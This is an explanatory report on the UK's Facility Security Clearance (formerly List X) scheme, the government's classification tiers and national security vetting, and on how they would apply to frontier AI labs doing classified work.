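# List X, security vetting and frontier AI labs in the United Kingdom

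## Classified information and the companies that hold it

The United Kingdom lets private companies keep secret government material on their own premises if the government has accredited the site and vetted the people who work with the material. Most of these companies are in defence research and manufacturing. The accreditation is now called Facility Security Clearance (FSC). Its older name, List X, goes back to the 1930s. An FSC covers one company site and allows it to hold British material at SECRET or above, or foreign partners' material at CONFIDENTIAL or above.

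A newer question is whether this arrangement suits companies that build artificial intelligence. Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training adjusts a model's weights, which are numbers (many billions of them in a large model), until the model performs well. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the files and has enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's help. A thief who steals the drawings of a jet engine, by contrast, must still build the engine.

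A frontier AI lab may do classified work for the British government. It may also own models that foreign states would like to steal, whether or not it does any government work. An arms maker's most sensitive material tends to come from its government contracts, while a lab's model weights usually come from its commercial business. The state could clear only the rooms and people that handle government secrets, hold the whole company to the standard of a defence contractor, or write separate security rules for AI developers that apply with or without a contract. Choosing among these options requires knowing what counts as government information, which the Government Security Classifications Policy (GSCP) defines.

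### The three tiers

The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, sets security policy across government. Its *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) divides government information into OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. The tier depends on the harm a leak would cause and the kind of attacker likely to want the information. Each tier has a minimum set of controls that includes those of the tiers below it, so the requirements for SECRET include those for OFFICIAL. Departments may add to the minimum but may not go below it. Physical objects can also be classified, because examining them may reveal a secret.

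| Tier | What belongs there | Expected attacker | Harm from compromise | Vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFFICIAL | Most information in the public sector and its partner organisations | A broad range: insiders, activists, leakers, competent hackers, criminals, some states | Often none; as a rule no more than moderate damage | Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) |
| SECRET | Very sensitive information that needs secure networks on dedicated physical infrastructure | Capable states, state-sponsored groups, some organised criminals, insiders | Threat to life; serious damage to security, foreign relations or the economy | Security Check (SC) for regular or uncontrolled access |
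| TOP SECRET | Exceptionally sensitive information that directly supports the national security of the UK or its allies | The most advanced hostile states, over long periods | Loss of life; exceptionally grave or long-term damage | Developed Vetting (DV) for regular or uncontrolled access |

The BPSS is a pre-employment check by the employer and does not give a person a clearance. SC and DV clearances follow from national security vetting, in which the government itself checks whether a person is fit to have access to sensitive assets.

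OFFICIAL is a broad tier, in which the Ministry of Justice's *Government Classification Scheme* places general administration, public safety, criminal justice and law enforcement. The Cabinet Office accepts that foreign intelligence services may attack this material with advanced methods, but explains that the government may have judged the cost of assured protection too high for what is at stake. It calls the result "proportionate rather than guaranteed protection". The aim is to stop attackers who use well-known techniques and to detect those who use better ones. Information that a foreign state badly wants can therefore stay at OFFICIAL if its loss would do only moderate damage, and a company that holds it will not have the defences of a SECRET site.

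At SECRET, the government aims to withstand capable states, including attacks they have built for a single target. The harms on the Cabinet Office's list include a direct threat to someone's life or liberty, damage that leaves British or allied forces unable to carry out a military task, a formal protest or sanction from a friendly country, and serious damage to critical national infrastructure. The list also includes harm to commercial, economic and financial interests that seriously damages the safety, security or prosperity of the UK or a friendly nation, so a department could in principle classify information as SECRET even if it had no military content.

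TOP SECRET is a narrower category, limited to information that directly supports or informs the national security of the UK or its allies and also needs extremely high assurance of protection from every threat. The Cabinet Office assumes that advanced hostile states will prioritise this material, commit money and people to obtaining it for years if necessary, and combine human agents with technical attacks.

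### OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and other markings

OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is a marking within OFFICIAL, although people who work with government often speak of it as a fourth level between OFFICIAL and SECRET. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read* (2024) makes this point twice, and the Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024) makes it in a footnote, which suggests that the mistake is common. The marking belongs on information that the government does not intend to publish and that would interest attackers, activists or the media. Losing such information would probably do moderate damage to the organisation's work or reputation and, in exceptional cases, could threaten a life.

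An AI lab needs Facility Security Clearance (FSC) only for work classified SECRET or above, so it could do a great deal of OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE work for a government department without an accredited site. Its staff would need the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) check but not security clearance, although the department could set stricter terms in the contract.

Information within a tier can carry other markings. A descriptor such as COMMERCIAL marks information whose disclosure could harm a company. A handling instruction such as RECIPIENTS ONLY limits a document to named people. National caveats, used only at SECRET and TOP SECRET, restrict access by nationality. The best known is UK EYES ONLY. Foreign nationals may not see material with this caveat, even if they have the right clearance, unless its creator consents. A lab with international staff might therefore have to keep some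 cleared employees off part of a project.

### A policy without a statute

The Cabinet Office describes the GSCP as an administrative system that "is not a statutory scheme", and no Act of Parliament creates its three tiers. The tiers operate alongside several Acts, which depend much more on what information contains than on how it is marked. Most offences under the Official Secrets Act 1989 require a damaging disclosure of information about particular subjects, including defence, intelligence and international relations, and the Act specifies who can commit them. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a department cannot refuse a request just because the information is classified; it has to show that an exemption applies. Under data protection law, a marking suggests only that the national security exemption may be relevant.

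An administrative policy binds a private company mostly through a contract. The contracting authority, the department or other body placing the classified contract, must tell the company which parts of the work are sensitive and how sensitive they are. In defence, it does this in a Security Aspects Letter or an equivalent contract clause. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre*, a contractor's special obligations take legal effect only once the ministry has given this written notice. The contractor must then confirm in writing that it understands the terms and will carry them out. The ministry regards the letter as the legal instrument through which it may have a contractor prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act.

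According to the Ministry of Defence, a supplier that lets its controls lapse risks financial penalties, loss of the contract and its FSC, and, in serious cases, prosecution under the Official Secrets Act or the National Security Act. All of these except prosecution work only against a company that has a contract or a clearance to lose.

The policy has no statutory basis, so the Cabinet Office can rewrite it without asking Parliament, and the government could adapt the tiers to AI work fairly quickly. For the same reason, the Cabinet Office cannot use the policy to impose duties on a company that has no dealings with government. Doing so would require some other legal power or the company's agreement.

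### Information from work for government

The GSCP covers information that people create, process or move as part of their work for the government. Several official documents restate this limit in slightly different words, and arguments about AI labs rely on the differences. The Cabinet Office's Quick Read applies the policy to information handled "by, within, or on behalf of" the government. *PPN 012* (2025), a procurement note for central government and the National Health Service, applies it to data that someone creates, processes, stores or manages as part of a government contract. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance 1.6* (2024), written for contractors and the bodies that hire them, is the most exact about companies, which must protect classified information that the government has entrusted to them or that they have produced under contract.

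A lab that runs tests for a department and writes up the results has produced government information, even if no official ever gave it classified material. *Industrial Security* (2018), which was written for departments and still used the name List X, states that departments own the classified information a contractor generates under their contracts and remain ultimately responsible for protecting it. A subcontractor takes on the same obligations as the main contractor for the classified material it handles.

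The policy's statement of scope limits it to work for the government. The definition of OFFICIAL therefore does not cover everything that a government supplier does, even though it mentions information that "partner organisations" create. None of these documents brings information under the policy simply because it is dangerous or because a hostile state would pay for it.

The Cabinet Office also applies the policy to assets that others entrust to the government, and gives foreign governments, international organisations, charities and private individuals as examples. On a natural reading, this would include a confidential file that a company lent to a department, and officials would have to protect their copy. Nothing in the policy suggests that the loan would change the status of the original on the company's computers.

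The creator of the information decides its tier, and only the organisation where it originated can change the classification later. Others may object, with reasons, as a contractor might if it thinks a department has overclassified its work.

To see how the tiers divide the work, suppose the Ministry of Defence hires a lab to adapt one of the lab's models to find military vehicles in satellite photographs.

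- The delivery schedule and the invoices are OFFICIAL. The page that sets out the lab's prices probably carries the -SENSITIVE marking and the descriptor COMMERCIAL.
- A test report that lists the vehicles and the kinds of camouflage that the model fails to detect is SECRET. An enemy who read it would know how to hide, and British forces could lose a capability they were relying on.
- A note on where some of the training images came from is TOP SECRET, because it would expose an extremely valuable intelligence operation and could cost a source's life.

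All three documents concern the same model, and the lab's engineers may have written them all. The lab would need an FSC to keep the test report or the note at its offices, but it could keep the invoices in an ordinary filing system. The original model, which the lab trained at its own expense before the ministry contacted it, has no obvious place on the list, and much of the dispute over securing labs concerns that gap.

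### From List X to the present policy

List X is older than the present three tiers, and for most of its life it worked alongside an earlier set of classifications. The last version of that set was the Government Protective Marking Scheme, under which a company needed List X status to hold material at CONFIDENTIAL or above. The Cabinet Office published the three-tier policy in October 2013, and it came into force in April 2014. The policy ended British use of CONFIDENTIAL and raised the List X threshold to SECRET. Many allies kept CONFIDENTIAL, so a British site still needs clearance to hold foreign material at that level.

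The original policy, which Bolsover District Council (2014) reproduced in its committee papers, required departments to apply consistent controls throughout their delivery partners and wider supply chain.

The first major revision came into force on 30 June 2023. It rewrote the definitions of the tiers, set out how staff should behave at each one, standardised the additional markings and added rules for remote work. Departments and their suppliers had twelve months to build the new policy into procurement, though the Cabinet Office expected most existing contracts to need no formal change. A second, much smaller revision followed on 5 August 2024. It adjusted the RECIPIENTS ONLY instruction, expanded the guidance on personal data and gave advice on old papers that still carried the earlier scheme's markings.

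There is no sign that the GSCP was revised again in 2025 or 2026. The government issued *PPN 012* in February 2025 to update an earlier note with the terminology of the Procurement Act 2023, and the note states that it does not change policy. In March 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications*, the public page that collects the policy and its guidance, still listed its last update as August 2024. Public bodies have continued to adopt the scheme since then. The Registers of Scotland's *Information classification policy* (2026), approved in August 2026, requires the agency's staff to follow the GSCP.

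Official guidance now uses the term FSC, "formerly known as 'List X'", but the Ministry of Defence's page for suppliers still uses the old name in its application form for an account on the "ListXtranet".

### Who runs the system

Three main bodies are involved, and a company that takes on SECRET material for the Ministry of Defence will deal with all of them.

The contracting authority places the classified contract, specifies which parts of it are classified and sponsors the company's clearance. It is usually a department or agency, but can also be an international organisation such as NATO, a foreign government that has a security agreement with the UK, or a company that already holds FSC and wants to subcontract.

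United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV) carries out most national security vetting, according to its *Vetting explained* (2025). It was formed in January 2017 by merging the vetting services of the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence, and moved into the Cabinet Office in April 2020, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). Under changes set out in a government fact sheet of July 2026, *Machinery of Government changes*, security vetting will move to a new OneGov Delivery Agency, which will run it at arm's length within the Cabinet Office's family of organisations. The same reorganisation gives the Cabinet Office, which writes the classification rules, responsibility for the AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced AI models, and its staff are the officials who work most closely with frontier labs.

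The Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC), part of the Ministry of Defence, accredits and inspects suppliers' sites, but for now only those of defence suppliers. Every other department accredits its own suppliers, so the office that inspects an AI lab would depend on which department had hired the lab. According to UK Government Security, the website of the government's security profession, ISAC aims to run pilots in smaller departments and expects to expand across government within three years.

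## How a company site is cleared to hold SECRET material

A contracting authority has to sponsor a company for FSC; the company cannot apply for itself. The company must also have what the Ministry of Defence calls a "legitimate reason" to keep material above OFFICIAL on its own premises. The usual reason is a contract at SECRET or above under which the company will do work or store material at its own site. An AI lab that feared theft, for example, could not use the scheme just to have the state inspect its defences.

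If a lab's engineers see SECRET material only inside a government building, they need personal clearance, but the lab does not need FSC. A department can sometimes use this arrangement to avoid accreditation. It works better for a few engineers who come in to give advice than for a project that needs the lab's own computers.

The company must also be registered at Companies House, and normally at least half of its directors must be British and live in the UK.

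Clearance belongs to a site, so a lab with three British offices would need to clear each one where it planned to keep SECRET material. Frontier labs often train and run their models in data centres owned by other companies. The Ministry of Defence's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified UK MOD Programmes* (2026) bars a supplier from releasing SECRET material to another company in the UK unless the receiving site holds FSC at the right level. A lab that wanted to process SECRET data in a rented data centre would probably have to find one with its own clearance. The ministry approves a release to a company abroad only if the foreign site has a current facility clearance, and that country's security authority then oversees the work. Clearing a lab's London office would therefore not allow the lab to send SECRET files to a parent company in California.

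A lab could also enter the scheme through a defence company that wanted to build the lab's model into a larger system. The defence company would act as the contracting authority, but would need the ministry's agreement before passing on any SECRET work.

### Talks and tenders

Before inviting bids, a contracting authority often needs to discuss the work with several companies, and may have to disclose secret information to explain what it wants. It cannot send anything above OFFICIAL to a company without FSC. But it can show or describe the material at its own premises to people who have passed the appropriate checks, and it must sponsor any vetting they need. When officials give information orally, they must make clear how it is classified and that the Official Secrets Act and the National Security Act apply to it. They may end the talks without explanation.

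At this stage the authority should also describe the sensitive parts of the work as clearly as it can, so that companies can estimate what security will cost them.

The next step depends on whether bidders need to hold SECRET material while they prepare their bids. If they do not, a company without FSC may bid, but the tender documents must state that it will receive the contract only if its site gains clearance. If bidders do need to hold the material, the company first needs a provisional FSC. ISAC makes due diligence checks with outside organisations and, if the contracting authority asks, assesses the physical security of the premises. The people who will handle the material also need the right checks. ISAC then confirms the provisional clearance, and the authority can release the tender documents. Because the physical standard for provisional clearance depends on how much risk the authority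 will accept for that tender, ISAC has to assess the site again, against the terms of the contract, if the company wins.

The Ministry of Defence's 2026 subcontracting rules bar defence companies from giving SECRET material to another British company that has only a provisional FSC. A lab with this status could therefore receive SECRET tender documents from the ministry, but not SECRET files from an arms maker.

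FSC is not supposed to help a company win work. The ministry does not require it for bidding, and its contracting authorities may not favour existing holders when shortlisting, because companies without it might bring a legal challenge. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm, also gives no preference to existing holders, and starts to sponsor an FSC for the winner's site if it lacks one. Louise Sandher-Jones, a junior defence minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that companies and individuals mostly do not need security clearance before they start to bid.

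Existing holders probably still have some advantage. The ministry prefers to keep SECRET tender material at places it has already approved. A company with a cleared site can start reading the material at once, while a newcomer must wait for provisional clearance or work in someone else's secure room. The newcomer's bid also has to include the cost of building work that its rival may have paid for years ago. None of this breaches the rule on preference, but it could discourage an AI company with no history in defence from bidding for a small contract.

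### From selection to the first classified work

The ministry chooses the winning company first, then has its site accredited, and then awards the contract. This order resolves an apparently circular requirement, since a company needs a SECRET contract to justify its clearance and needs clearance to receive the contract.

The chosen company fills in the Government Industry Security Assurance form and sends it to ISAC. ISAC then consults outside organisations, which the Ministry of Defence does not name in its public policy, to establish the company's professional competence and reliability. A related form, the F1686, gives an idea of what the ministry wants to know about a company. Defence companies use it to ask permission to subcontract work to a British company that has no FSC. They must give the subcontractor's history, former trading names and parent company, and name every company that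 holds more than a fifth of its shares or loan capital. For each director and each individual with a stake of that size, they must give place of birth, present and past nationalities, and every address in the last five years.

ISAC also appoints a security advisor, who reviews the site's physical security, management structures and procedures with the company and explains what it must improve to reach the required standard. That standard comes from GovS 007, the Cabinet Office's government-wide security standard. The company may choose how to meet this baseline.

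Computer systems partly follow a separate route. ISAC's assessment has to cover cyber security, but on its web page the Ministry of Defence refers sites that already have accredited IT systems to another team, CyDR. The building and the computers may matter about equally for a traditional manufacturer, but almost everything sensitive at an AI lab is on computers, so the lab would probably spend much of its effort on cyber security.

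When the site is ready, ISAC writes to the company to confirm that it has FSC. ISAC also informs the local police Special Branch and the police advisers who help businesses guard against terrorism.

If the checks raise concerns about the company or its directors, ISAC carries out a risk assessment, consults other authorities where necessary and records its reasons for granting or refusing clearance. National security may prevent it from telling a rejected company those reasons. The ministry's policy mentions no appeal. After a refusal, the contracting authority decides whether to turn to another bidder or run the competition again, and it cannot award the contract to the rejected company in the meantime. A lab with the best technical bid could therefore lose the contract and never learn which shareholder, director or incident caused the refusal.

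The ministry gives no standard time for any of this. Sandher-Jones (2026), in *Defence*, was asked in Parliament for the average time a small company needs to get security clearance for a defence contract, but gave no figure and said that vetting times vary from case to case. The time needed for building work must vary at least as much.

The company cannot start classified work as soon as it signs the contract. The ISAC advisor first visits to brief the director responsible for security and the manager who runs security at the site. The advisor and the company assess the threats to the site against the value of what it will hold, with help from Special Branch if needed. The advisor may then recommend further controls, such as structural changes, barriers, access controls or detection systems. The company may therefore discover some security costs after agreeing a price, although the contracting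 authority should have given it enough written advice during the tender to make large surprises unlikely.

### The Security Aspects Letter

The Ministry of Defence's *Security Aspects Letters and Contractual Security Conditions* (June 2026) contains the current rules for the Security Aspects Letter, in which the contracting authority sets out the classified parts of the work. The authority must send a letter with any tender or contract that has parts at OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above. It generally doesn't need to send one if the supplier will see classified material only on ministry premises, where officials can explain the classifications in person.

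The core of the letter is a two-column table that lists aspects of the work and their classifications. The aspects may include delivery dates, quantities, and the performance of the whole system and of individual parts. A detailed letter is usually OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE itself, because an adversary could use it as a guide to what is worth stealing. The ministry tries to keep the letter's classification low so that everyone who needs it can read it, and advises contracting authorities to put anything more secret in a separate annex.

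A letter may have to classify different aspects of a product separately. The ministry gives the example of a radio transmitter that may need no classification itself but uses a SECRET frequency. During manufacture, the company has to protect only the components from which someone could work out the frequency. Once they are assembled, the whole transmitter becomes SECRET. If nobody could learn the frequency without taking the transmitter apart, the company may be able to let people see the outside, as long as it stops them from opening it.

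The same reasoning would apply to the lab that adapts a model to find military vehicles in satellite photographs, if it trains the model further on SECRET images. If someone with the adapted weights could recover details of those images, or test the model to discover which kinds of camouflage defeat it, the letter would have to classify the weights as well as the images. Engineers would find this harder to judge than the radio, because nobody can confidently list everything a large model's weights might reveal.

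The supplier must sign to accept the letter before any work begins. It may question a classification at any time, and the ministry promises that doing so will not harm the supplier's interests. A lab might have good reason to object, since each additional item classified SECRET would mean more work in secure rooms and fewer colleagues who could help.

Each contract needs its own letter, even if it continues an earlier task, and each supplier may need a separate one. The contracting authority must review the letter at least once a year and whenever it amends the contract. Because the letter is a contractual document, issuing a new version requires a contract amendment. Updating the letter this way could be slow for AI work, in which a model may acquire a sensitive ability between reviews. However, the authority must also tell the supplier immediately of any change in what is classified.

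The letter can contain only information relevant to the supplier's work under that contract. The ministry's standard conditions for OFFICIAL and OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material also let suppliers use documents they generated outside the contract, subject to other people's intellectual property rights. For contracts at SECRET or above, a further clause, DEFCON 659A, requires the supplier to comply with GovS 007.

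### Security duties inside the company

The contract makes the company's board of directors responsible for the government material on its premises. The board has to assign the daily work to particular people, and the Ministry of Defence expects them to have defined roles.

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Board Level Contact | Controls security policy, gives the security staff authority and support, reports changes in ownership or control |
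| Facility Security Controller | Runs security at the site, plans controls for new contracts and building work, trains staff, investigates breaches |
| Personnel Security Controller | Decides which employees to put forward for vetting, keeps a record of their clearances and of why each person needs one |
| Cyber Security Officer | Oversees information security, reviews compliance, manages cyber incidents |
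| Crypto Custodian, if the site holds government cryptographic material | Receives, stores, distributes and disposes of that material |
| Atomic Liaison Officer, if the company needs information marked ATOMIC | Manages the protection of that information |

The first three must pass vetting and be British, though they may also hold another nationality. The ministry does not list either condition for the Cyber Security Officer, who might have the hardest of these jobs at an AI lab. An officer who worked on SECRET systems would still need clearance.

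One person may be both Facility Security Controller and Personnel Security Controller, which helps small companies. A large supplier, or one with substantial classified work, must have a full-time Facility Security Controller with supporting staff. A company with several sites may appoint a local contact at each one to report to a controller for the whole group.

Company Security Instructions explain the rules to employees. The controllers write them, the Board Level Contact approves them and the managing director signs them. Their classification should be as low as possible so that all the staff involved can read them. Gaining or keeping FSC also requires the Board Level Contact and the security staff to attend ISAC's briefings.

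Most of these arrangements predate the name FSC. The Ministry of Defence's *Security Requirements for List X Contractors* (2014) required a Board Level Contact, a Security Controller and written company instructions. At that time the contracting authority also had to approve the instructions. The present policy leaves approval to the company's Board Level Contact, so the government now relies more on inspections to find out whether the instructions are good enough.

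In both versions, the ministry notes that a company can use the same controls to protect its own technology and expertise. A lab might decide to keep its most valuable model weights behind the defences it built for a government contract, though the scheme does not require it to.

### Visitors, incidents and remote work

A visitor may enter a classified area only if the Facility Security Controller is satisfied that the visitor needs to know what is there, that they hold the right clearance, and that the relevant authority has agreed to the disclosure. A company that uses only part of its premises for classified work must keep other visitors out of that part. A cleared site can therefore have a few secure rooms and many ordinary ones, and a lab with a single SECRET contract would probably want this arrangement.

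Health and safety inspectors, tax officers and fire inspectors have a legal right to enter and may need to see areas where the company keeps secrets. Most of them have no high clearance, so the company usually escorts them and locks away or covers the material. A site must also have a plan for foreign inspectors, because the Chemical Weapons Convention allows another member state to demand an inspection of any building in the UK. The ministry considers such a visit to an industrial site very unlikely but warns that some inspectors might use it to collect intelligence.

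Visits between countries need more notice. Foreign nationals who want access to classified material at a British site generally have to apply through their own security authorities or their embassy in London. The request goes to the Ministry of Defence's International Visits Control Office, and the ministry asks visitors to allow 20 working days. British staff travelling to the United States to discuss classified work have to apply at least 35 working days before the visit if the request goes through the embassy in Washington. This would be a considerable change for a lab whose researchers are used to joining colleagues in San Francisco at a day's notice, but only for trips that involve classified work.

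The Facility Security Controller must immediately report any breach to the contracting authority and, where appropriate, to the police. The company then investigates, records the outcome in a register and sends the authority a full report with an analysis of the damage. It must also report incidents that involve classified material to the ministry's warning and reporting point for the defence industry. These reporting rules would not apply if thieves copied a lab's commercial model from a network with no classified material on it.

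The ministry allows remote work with information up to OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE if the Facility Security Controller approves and the company has suitable safeguards. At SECRET and above, it rarely permits remote work, and then only with the ISAC advisor's prior written consent, so engineers on a SECRET project will usually have to do that work at the cleared site.

### Inspections, costs and sanctions

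ISAC visits a site every two years if it holds material up to SECRET and every year if it holds TOP SECRET material. It also repeats its checks on the company after any change in ownership or the executive board.

Between visits, the Ministry of Defence relies on the company to report changes that might affect security, including changes to its buildings, its IT and the people in the main security posts. An AI company may replace much of its computing equipment and double its staff in the two years between inspections. The duty to report makes up for this long gap only if the company recognises which changes matter and is willing to report them.

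ISAC charges nothing for accreditation. The company pays for any changes it must make to its site, infrastructure and administration, although the contracting authority may lend it security equipment. The government may end up paying some of the cost, because the ministry encourages bidders to include the installation of security controls in their prices.

A company with poor security can face contractual penalties, lose the contract or its FSC, or be prosecuted. If a contracting authority ends a contract because the supplier broke its security conditions, ISAC and the Cabinet Office's Government Security Secretariat must be told, so the company's reputation may suffer outside the department it worked for.

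Losing FSC would stop all of a site's work with SECRET material, and a company that sells mainly to the armed forces might not survive that. A frontier lab with a large commercial business would probably lose only a small part of its income. Short of prosecution, the ministry therefore has less power over such a lab than over a typical defence contractor.

When a contract ends and the company no longer needs to hold classified material, the contracting authority must ensure that the company returns the material or securely destroys it. The authority must also tell ISAC that the classified work, which was the reason for the company's clearance, is over.

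### The rules in force in December 2026

Version 1.4 of the ministry's FSC policy, from March 2024, still appears to be current. It made only small changes to the previous version, clarifying a paragraph on security briefings and replacing "contractor" with "supplier". The log on ISAC's web page (Ministry of Defence, 2025) dates the last update of the policy to 13 March 2024, and no later entry mentions a new version. The Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), an index of notices to industry that the ministry updated on 2 December 2026, still includes the 2023 notice that introduced the policy and shows no replacement. The ministry also sends notices to cleared suppliers through a restricted website, the ISAC Vault, so it may have made changes that outsiders cannot see.

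Defence Equipment and Support, which buys and maintains military equipment, used to host ISAC. That organisation is now part of the National Armaments Director Group, which the Ministry of Defence set up in March 2025 to bring together its work on procurement, science and infrastructure. The group was complete by April 2026, according to the ministry's *NAD Group fully established as Deputy NAD Andy Start retires*. Markson (2026) reported in *Andy Start departs MoD after completing procurement restructure* that the group also includes Dstl.

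For companies that want clearance, the move seems to have changed little besides names and an email address. The Ministry of Defence described sponsorship and the requirements for FSC in the same terms in November 2026 as it had in August 2025. ISAC remains in the part of the ministry that buys equipment, so its inspectors still belong to the same organisation as the officials who want a contract to go ahead.

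### Why outsiders cannot check

A company's FSC status is OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. The Ministry of Defence explains that publicity would draw attention to the kind of material on the site and so increase the threat to it. A supplier may disclose its status only to government personnel and to other companies with FSC. It may not mention the clearance in advertisements, publicity or exhibition material, and its job advertisements must not draw undue attention to classified projects. A defence company that needs to know whether a possible subcontractor has FSC asks ISAC.

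A public register of cleared sites would give saboteurs a list of possible targets. In November 2026 the ministry and MI5, the domestic security service, warned that Russian sabotage attempts were increasing across Europe and urged British defence firms to strengthen their security (Chapman, 2026, *MI5 and the MOD warn Ukraine suppliers of Russian attacks*). The ministry also published an alert for organisations that directly support Ukraine's armed forces.

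Outsiders therefore cannot check which AI companies, if any, have a cleared site in the UK. A published defence contract does not prove that a company has one, because the work may be at OFFICIAL or may take place in a government building. Nor can outsiders infer from a company's silence that it has no cleared site, since a lab with FSC would have to keep quiet about it. If the government extended the scheme to frontier labs, a lab could not cite its clearance to reassure the public about its security, and independent researchers could not compare the records of cleared and uncleared labs.

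## How private-sector staff are vetted

Employees who work with SECRET material need personal clearance, whether at a cleared company site or in a government building. The lightest check covers little more than a person's identity, work history and criminal record. The heavier ones include a long interview and a review of household finances.

### Levels of vetting

The department responsible for a post decides how much vetting it requires. UKSV's guidance, *National security vetting* (2024), describes the clearance levels below and a check for airport and airline staff that is not relevant to AI labs.

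| Level | What it allows | Checks | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | OFFICIAL material; exceptionally, supervised access to SECRET with written permission | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | None set |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) and Level 1B | Work close to public figures at risk of attack; material useful to terrorists; unescorted entry to certain sites | BPSS, security questionnaire, employer's records, spent and unspent convictions, MI5 records; interview only if concerns arise | 10 years; 5 for contractors without FSC |
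| Security Check (SC) | Long-term, frequent and uncontrolled access to SECRET; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | As for CTC, plus credit and financial history; interview only exceptionally | 10 years; 7 for contractors without FSC |
| Enhanced SC (eSC) | Regular, uncontrolled access to SECRET and occasional controlled access to TOP SECRET, in designated posts | As for SC, plus financial and internet questionnaires, full review of finances, interview | No separate period |
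| Developed Vetting (DV) | Frequent and uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET; any access to TOP SECRET codeword material | As for SC, plus full review of finances, interview, interviews with referees | 7 years, including for contractors without FSC if they manage vetted staff effectively |
| Enhanced DV (eDV) | A very small number of posts that need more assurance than DV gives | Much as for DV, plus questions on family and travel, interview with supervisor | No separate period |

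Codeword material is information that only people admitted to a particular restricted group may see. Every level from CTC upwards covers spent convictions, which are old enough that the law lets a person keep them from most employers. CTC and Level 1B involve the same checks for the same kinds of post. UKSV introduced Level 1B in October 2022, when it was trying to redesign the whole system.

Someone who never opens a SECRET file may still need SC if they could cause the same damage as a person with access, or if they will know enough to piece together a SECRET plan or project. At a lab, this might include an administrator who controls the servers for a SECRET project, or a manager who sees only each team's schedule but can work out what the teams are building. A lab that counts only the engineers on a classified contract will probably underestimate how many staff need vetting.

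Contractors without FSC have shorter review periods, probably because they are supervised less closely. A department may set even shorter periods for groups such as subcontractors if they have less day-to-day oversight, and it may review anyone early if it sees a specific risk.

### One engineer's application

Suppose the lab that is adapting its model to find military vehicles in satellite photographs wants an engineer to work every week with TOP SECRET records of where the training images came from. She needs DV but cannot apply for it herself. According to UKSV's guide for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2024), a sponsor must confirm that her role requires clearance and that she has passed the BPSS check. The sponsor is often the company's security controller. If the lab has no authority to sponsor its own staff, the organisation that requires her clearance, here the Ministry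 of Defence, sponsors her instead.

The sponsor opens an application, and the engineer receives a link to a security questionnaire. Among other things, she names supervisors and referees who can tell UKSV about her. The checks may extend to other people she mentions, such as her partner.

UKSV then compares her answers with the lab's files on her, including staff reports, sick leave and any security incidents. It also checks her criminal record, her credit history and any information MI5 holds on her. If she ignores a request for more information, UKSV may cancel the application. If she needed only SC, the process would usually end here, without an interview.

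DV includes a fuller review of an applicant's finances. UKSV may ask for three months of bank and credit card statements, her payslips, her latest mortgage statement, details of every loan, and savings and investment documents. The review covers her assets, debts, income and spending, including any she shares with a spouse or partner. An engineer at a frontier lab may own shares in the company worth more than her home, and she will probably have to document them. The vetting officers want to know whether anyone could bribe or blackmail her, and wealth does not in itself count against her.

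The interview usually takes place by video call and lasts about three hours. It covers her loyalty and honesty, her family and relationships, any past drug use, her money, general political views, foreign travel and hobbies. UKSV warns applicants that some questions will be intrusive, but says that its officers do not make moral judgements and that the things people are ashamed of usually have little or no significance for security. But lying or withholding information can lead UKSV to refuse the clearance or withdraw it later. An officer also interviews her referees.

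Few people would be this frank if they thought their employer or the newspapers might read the results. During a political row over vetting in April 2026, Mike Clancy, general secretary of the union Prospect, argued in Bectu's *Confidential nature of security vetting must be maintained* (2026) that the system needs the full confidence of the people it vets. Prospect represents vetted workers in private companies as well as the public sector.

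The Institute for Government's *Government security vetting* explains that the assessor weighs everything favourable and unfavourable against the security requirements of the role. There is no pass mark. If the engineer has done something that raises concern, the assessor considers how serious it was, how often and why she did it, whether it exposes her to pressure, and what it implies about her reliability. The assessor also considers how open she has been and whether she has tried to put the problem right. A debt that she declared and is repaying would probably count against her less than a smaller one she hid.

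A question to ministers, UK Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026), lists five possible outcomes of DV from UKSV's guidance: clearance, clearance with aftercare (monitoring between formal reviews), clearance with caveats or restrictions, refusal, and refusal that leads to a review.

UKSV advises people not to leave their current job until the sponsor has confirmed the clearance and a start date. If the engineer already works for the lab, she can keep doing unclassified work there while she waits. A lab that recruits someone specially for the project may wait months for them to start, and they may accept another offer in the meantime.

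### After clearance

UKSV describes its checks as a snapshot, which others must keep up to date. Its guide for existing clearance holders, *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2026), requires the engineer to report a change of name or nationality, a new partner, a divorce and most dealings with the police. She must also report a significant change in her finances, such as bankruptcy or a large inheritance. Selling lab shares for a large sum would probably count. Because she has DV, she must report a new lodger or housemate too.

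Each year she fills in a security appraisal form, as do holders of eSC and eDV, and her line manager, supervisor or the company's security controller assesses whether she is still suitable. If she ignores reminders, the lab and the relevant department may agree to suspend her clearance or let it lapse. Her manager is also supposed to watch for negligent or worrying behaviour throughout the year. At a lab with little experience of classified work, that manager might be a researcher who has never supervised a vetted employee.

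Colleagues with SC must also report most changes, but they complete an annual appraisal only if their department requires it. Their formal reviews can be ten years apart, or seven if the lab has no FSC. Between reviews, the government relies heavily on what they and their managers choose to report, so vetting offers limited protection against someone who turns hostile after receiving clearance.

The clearance belongs to the sponsor, not the engineer. If she moves to another company that does classified work, her new sponsor can ask UKSV to transfer the clearance at the same level or a lower one. If she no longer needs DV, her sponsor can arrange to keep the SC part of it. She must not mention her clearance level online, including on professional networking profiles. If she stays on the project, her DV comes up for renewal within seven years. UKSV then repeats the same checks but may leave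 out the interviews with referees.

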